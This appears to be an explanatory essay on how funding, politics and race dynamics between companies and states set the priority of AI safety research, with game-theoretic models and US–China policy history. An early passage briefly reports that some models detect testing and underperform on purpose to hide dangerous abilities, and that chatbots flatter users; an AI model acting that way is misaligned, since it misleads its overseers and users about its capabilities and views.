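# How politics and geopolitics decide the priority of AI safety research

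## What AI safety research is, who pays for it and how its priority is measured

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of human control. It competes with work on making the same systems more capable, because both need money, skilled staff, computing power and the attention of the officials who write budgets and laws. The number of people working full-time on the dangers of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2015 to about 1,100 in 2025, and one foundation expects to commit more than a billion dollars to the field in 2026. Over the same years, the United States and Britain set up state bodies to test AI models, companies and governments began to treat AI as a race, and the subject entered election campaigns.

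It is hard to say how much politics contributed to the growth of safety research. The growth itself is uncertain, because people who count safety research disagree about what belongs in it. Growth is also different from priority, which is the share of money, staff, computing power, access to models and official attention that safety research receives compared with work on capability.

### Where the field begins and ends

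*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes technical safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". One of its examples is testing. Some models can now tell when they are being tested and may hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, so safety research includes designing tests that still work on these models.

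Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, chatbots tend to flatter users and sometimes agree with their harmful beliefs, and alignment researchers look for ways to train out this tendency. AI security research addresses deliberate threats, such as AI-aided cyberattacks and weapons development, and the theft of models. Before a company releases a model for anyone to download, its security team might retrain a copy for harmful purposes to see how much it could help an attacker.

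These boundaries matter mostly when someone adds up a budget. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This makes a chatbot less likely to help someone who wants to poison people, but it also makes the chatbot pleasant enough to sell. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned wiki page, includes the method in its estimate of what AI companies spend on safety. A stricter definition would count much of that spending as product development, and the total would be far smaller.

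Research on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as racial bias, raises the same difficulty. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two separate camps, with about 83% of the links in their network staying inside one camp or the other. Measured growth depends heavily on whether ethics papers are included. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers the conferences accepted, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety's share alone therefore grew about thirteenfold, while the combined share of safety and ethics a little more than doubled, from roughly 5% to roughly 12%.

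Counts also differ on whether they include policy work, and Casper and Mindermann exclude it. Their definition removes nearly half the field's staff, because about 500 of the roughly 1,100 people working in it in 2025 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Some money labelled "AI safety" pays for no research at all. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported on donors who were spending it on elections.

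### Who pays, and what each can give

AI companies can contribute the most to safety research because they own things that nobody else can buy. A developer has a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for weeks or months before releasing it, and decides who may study it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place outside evaluators within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would be unusually generous, but it would still be the company's choice, so outside researchers depend on the firms whose products they examine for their best material.

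Philanthropic foundations can fund safety research quickly. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation's head of AI grantmaking describes approving $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into safety work, twelve days after the first conversation. The foundation also encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, but it cannot give them access to unreleased models.

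Governments can sometimes test models before release, and the American centre CAISI and the British institute UK AISI have both done so under agreements with the developers. Both began as AI Safety Institutes. In 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British one became the AI Security Institute. The American centre took the name CAISSI in 2026. Governments can also provide classified knowledge about weapons, research grants, publicly owned computers and, if legislators choose, legal compulsion. Ministers oversee their budgets, which makes them the most exposed of the four sources to a change of government.

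Universities supply researchers and much of the published work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared selected universities and AI companies from January 2020 to March 2025, splitting the credit for joint papers. The universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies 255, but these papers made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI research (20%) than of the universities' (14%). Academics are freer to publish findings that embarrass a company, but they seldom have the computing power to train models near the frontier.

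### How much money, how many people, how many papers

Nobody has a reliable figure for total spending. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that it was $700 million to $1.25 billion in 2025, with $400–700 million from companies, $150–250 million from philanthropy, $100–200 million from governments and $50–100 million from universities. But Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations), which is more than the estimate for all philanthropy. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, or from the difference between committing money and spending it. Either way, the total is best treated as an order of magnitude.

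Philanthropic funding is the easiest kind for outsiders to see. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million under those three headings in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By late summer 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year, including $352 million in August alone. Actual spending rises more slowly than these totals because some commitments cover several years. The research group Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. The foundation lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026, although some of that work guards against weapons that AI might help to build.

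*AI safety funder bulletin* summarized the other donors' giving in July 2026, though much of the summary is best guesses from public statements. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned to give $20–40 million. With Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the total is about $1.3 billion, minus any money counted twice because one funder gave it to another. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, could add a great deal, but the $1 billion it has announced for 2026 covers all its causes. Estimates for 2019 and 2020, which used a narrower definition, ranged from $10 million to $50 million a year.

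Staff numbers are less certain. The figure of 1,100 for 2025 (600 technical, 500 other) comes from guessing how many people work full-time at each organisation, based on team pages and published work. The same method gave 400 in 2022. Later revisions have tended to raise such counts by adding organisations the first count missed, so 1,100 is probably too low. It is also a year old, and training fellowships for newcomers expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though not all of them will find jobs in the field.

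Safety staff appear to be a small share of the workforce at AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money for more powerful systems. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The count has no stated definition of safety work, and more than half of the 373 are at OpenAI.

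Papers are the easiest thing to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
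| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2025 share is close to the 6.4% in *Whose Safety?*, which covers more conferences, and this is somewhat reassuring. But the classifier put fairness, truthfulness and model reliability into other categories, and the conferences miss a lot of safety work, which often appears as preprints, reports and blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers dealt with control, the study of how to contain a model that its developers do not trust, although safety groups treat it as a major line of research. The table is better evidence of how mainstream computer science has taken up safety than of the field's size.

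### Why a larger budget can mean a lower priority

A country can spend more on safety research while safety's share of its AI research spending falls. If it spends $10 million a year on safety and $90 million on capability, safety gets 10% of the total. If the safety budget later doubles to $20 million while capability spending grows fivefold to $450 million, safety's share falls to a little over 4%. The minister responsible can still report that the safety budget has doubled. The country would have twice as many safety researchers, but each of them would have more new systems to understand.

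Funding for AI capabilities may be growing faster than funding for safety in 2026. Casper and Mindermann report that revenue from frontier models grew more than fivefold in a year, while the largest safety donor is on course to not quite triple its commitments. Revenue pays for research, but it is not a measure of research spending. They also expect the year's investment in AI to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which means several hundred billion dollars. Philanthropy of $1.3 billion is well under 1% of that. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research, because much of the investment buys data centres that serve customers. Casper and Mindermann still judge that capability investment outpaces safety efforts.

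Safety's share of AI research depends on what is counted, and each available measure is flawed. *How much of AI labs research is safety* sorts companies' publications by title, but DeepMind lists its papers while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on a website, so the companies are hard to compare. Anthropic has proposed that companies report how they divide computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. This estimate covers only one week at one company, and it does not show the size, pay or influence of the safety team. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*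 (2026), so the percentage does not reflect the whole effort.

AI companies divide their computing power among safety research, capability research and serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 10 for safety, 40 for capability research and 50 for customers. If it moves 10 units from customers to safety, safety's share of research computing rises from 20% to 33% without any cut to capability research. Whether that is enough depends on assumptions about how AI goes wrong. In one of Gan's scenarios, full-speed development ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Taking computing power from customers early on lowers that to 51%, and the best rule that also cuts capability research improves on this by less than a percentage point. These figures depend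 on the model and the numbers chosen for it. Still, a company can raise safety's share without slowing capability research, so a rising share is weak evidence that a race has eased.

### What it takes to show that politics was the cause

AI safety funding that rises after an election may have risen for other reasons. To show convincingly that a political event changed funding, a researcher needs the date of the event, a later decision by someone with authority (preferably with recorded reasons), and a budget line that the decision changed. The researcher also needs a similar budget that the event could not have affected, to show what would have happened anyway. People most often leave out this comparison.

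Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for committing more money to AI safety are not political, although the timing might suggest otherwise. Its safety commitments doubled in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to the White House, and have grown faster still in 2026, a year of public alarm about AI. The foundation says that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, judging by recent technical progress, and that new donors may soon appear, so organisations should be ready to use their money.

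Donors do not always give their real reasons, so comparing their safety funding with their other giving is better evidence than their explanations. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its giving across all causes grew by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. Safety's share of that total rose from about a quarter to about a third, so its priority rose much less than the doubling of safety funding suggests. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that in 2026 the foundation raised its commitment to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. American AI policy cannot explain that nearly sixfold increase. It is more likely that one donor decided to give money away faster in several fields at once.

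The AI boom may have increased funding for safety research. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. If so, the race to build more capable systems has been enriching these funders of safety research, and a crash in AI shares would cut their budgets even without any political decision.

One donor's choice cannot explain much of the growth in safety papers at conferences. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of the 954 that the team could check in 2026 did. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had given computer scientists a powerful, badly understood system to experiment on, and the British government held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Either event could have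 drawn researchers in, and the timing fits both. The share of ethics papers stayed flat, which is evidence against a third explanation, that academics became more worried about AI in general. That evidence does not show how much of the rise was due to technology and how much to politics.

Public budgets offer a better chance of separating the effects of politics from those of technical progress. CAISI and UK AISI test many of the same models, so the US and UK governments learn of technical progress at about the same time. If one government changes hands and its institute's funding or instructions change soon after, while the other institute's stay the same, technical progress is a poor explanation for the difference.

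## How a race can lower every competitor's safety effort

In a race dynamic, each competitor puts less effort into safety or delays less because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Every competitor's safety budget may therefore shrink at once, and researchers could not then measure the effect of rivalry by comparing a government it affected with one it didn't. They have instead used game theory, which works out what self-interested competitors would do under stated assumptions, and more recently experiments with paid volunteers. These methods can identify what has to be true for a race to lower safety, including some conditions that governments and companies could change, but they cannot settle whether the United States and China are in fact racing.

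### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a deliberately simple model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

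A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by a gap d, and the leader chooses safety level s. If the laggard lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard must make up the gap by cutting its own safety level to just below s − d, which makes its average payoff just below s − d as well. It prefers to stay behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that keeps it ahead, which is min(1, d/e), where 1 is complete safety.

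With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same gap and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. It goes no higher because the laggard would then gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8, for example, the laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.5 and get a payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. At 0.6, both options give it 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

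The leader wins in both cases but still cuts safety, which at enmity 0.5 hurts both teams. If the laggard could make a binding promise not to overtake, the leader would choose complete safety and receive 1 instead of 0.6, while the laggard would receive 0.5 instead of 0.3. The danger arises because the laggard has no way to make that promise believable.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the runner-up tends to be closer behind. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The average gap between the top two of n teams is then μ/(n + 1). For μ = 1, their formulas give the following figures.

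| Teams | Average gap | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) presents a newer model with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

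The percentages mean little outside the model because they depend on μ, and nobody knows the right value of μ for AI. Setting μ to 1 assumes that a team could make up the largest possible difference in skill just by dropping its precautions. If skill matters twice as much (μ = 2), the chance of disaster for two teams with enmity 1 falls from 67% to 42%. The model is more useful for showing that closer rivals, more rivals and greater enmity all lower the leader's safety when capabilities are public.

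### Whether it helps to know a rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out how the race goes when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that because nobody can yet tell how hard powerful AI is to build. The chances of disaster with two teams are as follows:

| Assumptions | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
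| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest in every row of the table when a team does not know whether it is ahead or behind. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting precautions would change the result, and if it was going to win anyway, cutting them adds risk without any benefit.

The other two columns are harder to rank. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so a dangerous winner appears only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, a dangerous winner appears whenever the top two teams are close. As skill becomes more important, the danger falls faster when capabilities are private, so public capabilities become the riskier condition. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public capabilities are safer, as in the last row. The claim in the paper's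 abstract that danger rises with the teams' knowledge is therefore too simple, and the paper includes this exception in its discussion of the results.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes a larger revision by adding luck. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In the revised model, a team with a lead of k in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5, a 73% chance at m = 10 and more than 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the leader's safety is again min(1, d/e). The laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, which in the example above is 0 at enmity 1 and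 0.3 at enmity 0.5.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution improves a competitor's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness (m) also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In simulations with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting precautions, and a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to compete, while one that cannot see its rival's position keeps competing hard for longer.

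*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft by the same researchers that focuses on AI, suggests what might determine how decisive a lead is. If companies can reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods, a small lead may settle the race and secrecy may be safer. If success depends on finding new ideas, luck matters more and openness is safer. This makes disclosure rules difficult to write, because decisiveness is very hard to measure.

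Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In one, the US Air Force believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model's prediction that a state will take risks if it wrongly thinks it is behind. But the figures show only how fast the United States armed, not whether anyone dropped precautions. There is also only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, which is too few to test the theory.

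The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is doubtful for AI because several companies may have dangerous systems in use at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's precautions, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. When neither side knows its capability, each chooses the original model's safety level multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), where e is enmity. With equal weights and enmity of 0.9, this factor is 0.55, so a state that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 chooses 0.44.

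This is a form of moral hazard. Each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its precautions, but those precautions now provide only part of the overall safety, and some of the benefit goes to the rival. The loser also tends to be the less capable state, which has usually taken fewer precautions. Another extension lets states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. A careful state then reduces its own safety effort when it faces a careless one, so one state's good intentions give only partial protection.

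### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents the argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The paper assumes that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ (psi).

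Suppose ψ is 1, and a country reaches a capability of 6 if it develops AI carefully and 10 if it races. If both countries are careful, each has a security of 6 − 6 = 0. If only one races, its security is 4 and the careful country's is −4. If both race, each has a security of 0, the same as if both had been careful, but their systems are less safe. Each country is better off racing whatever its rival does. Catalini and colleagues conclude that countries will reduce alignment to the lowest level they can tolerate.

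The formula doesn't fully support this conclusion. An extra unit of a country's own capability adds one unit of security for any value of ψ, so the country would race even if ψ were zero. The value of ψ affects only how much one country's racing hurts the other. At ψ = 0.5, each country gets 5 units of security if both race and 3 if both take care, so on this measure there is no dilemma. Racing is a mistake only because of the danger of misaligned AI, which Catalini and colleagues discuss but leave out of the formula. A country that took this danger seriously would include it and might then decide not to race.

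*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma on similar grounds. It argues that the risks of racing are large, that the prize may be smaller than people suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. The obstacle would then be mistrust, which is easier to fix than a constant incentive to cheat.

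### How people behave in a race game

These models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually choose. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed data from 338 people in 172 pairs. The game closely resembles earlier theoretical models such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move faster.

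In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of ending the race, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

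In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe earns 121.6 if there is no setback. With the risk of a setback included, the expected score is about 109 points in the 10% group, 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group. Against such a rival, always choosing Unsafe therefore beats always choosing Safe only in the 10% group. Participants still often chose Unsafe in all three groups.

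The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60% group, and a measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The positive findings come from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

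The most robust of them was a response to the rival's last choice. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two were level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

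Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. A setback lost the player some points and harmed nobody else, whereas a disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues hurts every team. And an individual who plays for a few minutes has no board, voters, regulator or safety team. The experiment does offer some evidence that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, even among people with no particular taste for risk.

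Language models seem to be a poor, if cheap, substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier models on the same game and on a version for more than two companies, and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people did. A simulated race between AI players may therefore exaggerate how uniformly real competitors would behave.

### When rivalry leaves safety intact

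Rivalry reduces safety only when precautions slow a company down. The argument of Catalini and colleagues depends on alignment slowing the growth of capability, but some alignment work speeds it up. A company in a race has a reason to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, because it also makes a chatbot easier to sell. That incentive does not extend to research on dangers that customers never notice. Catalini and colleagues warn that if buyers cannot tell a carefully checked product from a reckless one, the cheaper reckless product wins.

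The risk of being caught can give companies a reason to develop safely. In a model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe company that is caught gets nothing from that round. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, an unsafe company captures 60% of the market against a safe rival, compared with the 50% it would get by being safe too. A one-in-six chance of being caught cancels that gain. The cost of precautions and the final prize for winning would raise the chance needed.

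A large lead can also protect safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose gap is at least as big as its enmity can be completely safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of competition between states, finds that if hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a lead is an awkward policy goal because the usual way to get one is to race. A lead also does not guarantee restraint, since the leader may find that waiting for safety research to catch up would sacrifice too much.

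It might seem that a catastrophe which would ruin every company should make them all careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it may have no effect. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out payoffs that show why. Suppose that launching a powerful AI costs a company $1 billion and goes safely half the time. If it goes wrong, every company loses $100 billion. If it goes well, the first company gets 90% of a market worth V and the second gets 10%. The expected payoffs, in billions of dollars, are:

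- going first: 0.45V − 50 − 1
- going second: 0.05V − 50

The expected loss of $50 billion appears in both lines, so it cancels when a company compares them. Going first is better if the market is worth more than $2.5 billion, but the first company expects to make money only if the market is worth more than about $113 billion. Between those values, a company would launch at an expected loss because it believes its rival will launch if it doesn't.

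Liability changes the comparison if it falls only on the company that launches. Suppose a court would make that company pay a further $100 billion after a disaster. This adds $50 billion to the expected cost of going first and nothing to the expected cost of waiting, so going first is better only if the market is worth more than $127.5 billion. However, no company can pay more than it owns, and the worst disasters might leave no court to collect. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability with compulsory insurance, which would at least make companies pay for the risk of smaller failures.

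Sharing the prize makes going first less attractive. If the second company received 40% of the market instead of 10%, the threshold above which going first is better would rise from $2.5 billion to $10 billion. With an equal split, going first would never be better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to a pledge to share extreme profits. A team that will receive part of the winner's profits has less reason to mind losing, which in that model lowers enmity and makes the leading team safer.

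In those calculations the disaster risk cancels out because each company expects its rival to launch anyway. If holding back could persuade the rival to hold back too, the shared loss would affect each company's decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this possibility using a model in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

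The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, safety advances at half the top speed of development, and a firm gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from its rival's. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above 1, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can last, depending on the firms' expectations. At a rate of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races, although both firms would be better off with a lasting slowdown.

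If safety research advances at 90% of the top speed of development instead of half, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms have reason to hold back at much lower levels of danger. A government that funds safety research could therefore weaken the race as well as reduce the risk directly. This might not end the race, because in the version where risk rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable however close safety research comes to that top speed.

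Agreements between rivals depend on how quickly each would discover cheating. Fudenberg and Koh consider a pact in which each firm keeps to the pace of safety research as long as the other does, and races if it finds that the other has cheated. If firms can hide a new model until they release it, one that cheats builds a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the pact holds only if the rival can respond soon enough. Knowing a rival's capability makes everyone safer in this model, whereas it could increase the danger in the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly, so they can also use the information to reward restraint.

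If an agreement ended the race between AI firms, their impatience for profits would still give them a reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes this impatience from two other pressures, competition between firms and each firm's disregard for the risk it imposes on others. The agreement would also need inspectors who could see models before release, because a pact that covers only released models leaves firms time to cheat. Anthropic's plan to place outside evaluators inside the company would shorten that time if its rivals did the same and each company trusted the reports from the others' evaluators.

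## How the argument about losing to China is used against safety measures

American politicians and AI companies often oppose safety measures with an argument about China that is much simpler than the formal race models:

1. Whichever country leads in advanced AI will gain decisive power over the others.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Safety measures slow AI development down.
4. Safety measures therefore risk defeat by China.

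A person can accept all four statements and still support a safety measure. Suppose a testing rule raises the chance of a Chinese victory from 20% to 25% and lowers the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 5%. The rule is worth having for anyone who thinks the disaster would be worse than the defeat. Opponents also have to show that defeat would be worse, or that the rule would do very little to prevent a disaster.

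### From a case for spending to a case against rules

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used those fears. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication on AI politics.) In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

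In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act. The commission mainly called for spending, including more federal money for AI research and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, but it also asked for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* points out that the commission also warned against delay in adopting AI. Opponents of regulation soon used the same warning to argue against rules.

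By 2024, opponents of AI regulation were using the China argument against California's bill SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta had by then spent more than $85 million on a campaign group, the American Edge Project, whose adverts described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation".

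In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House their proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) compares several of these submissions. OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI, but it cited China's progress as a reason for federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful system quickly. Fear of losing to China can therefore also support a safety measure, if the measure helps the government anticipate developments in AI.

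In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. The ban did not become law, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also discouraged states from regulating AI. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The draft included a voluntary scheme for testing the safety of models. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks had first indicated that he would not oppose the scheme, but later told Trump that it might turn into a licensing system in practice.

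Trump gave a similar answer on 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported his reply that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none. House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned against losing the lead to China, but called for "some safety measures" and a meeting with industry leaders to work them out. Fear of China gives politicians a reason to keep safety measures light, but it does not always lead them to reject the measures.

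### Whether AI gives decisive power

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out why some people think a small lead in AI could become decisive. In their view, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, the leading country's systems improve faster than its rivals', so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks. Eventually it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself, which is called a decisive strategic advantage.

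In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) illustrate why a short lead could matter so much. They suppose that AI makes research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, and the United States might not yet have deployed the last of the nuclear missile submarines it is now building. Those submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, which better sensors could change. A country with a one-year lead would be ten years ahead at today's pace.

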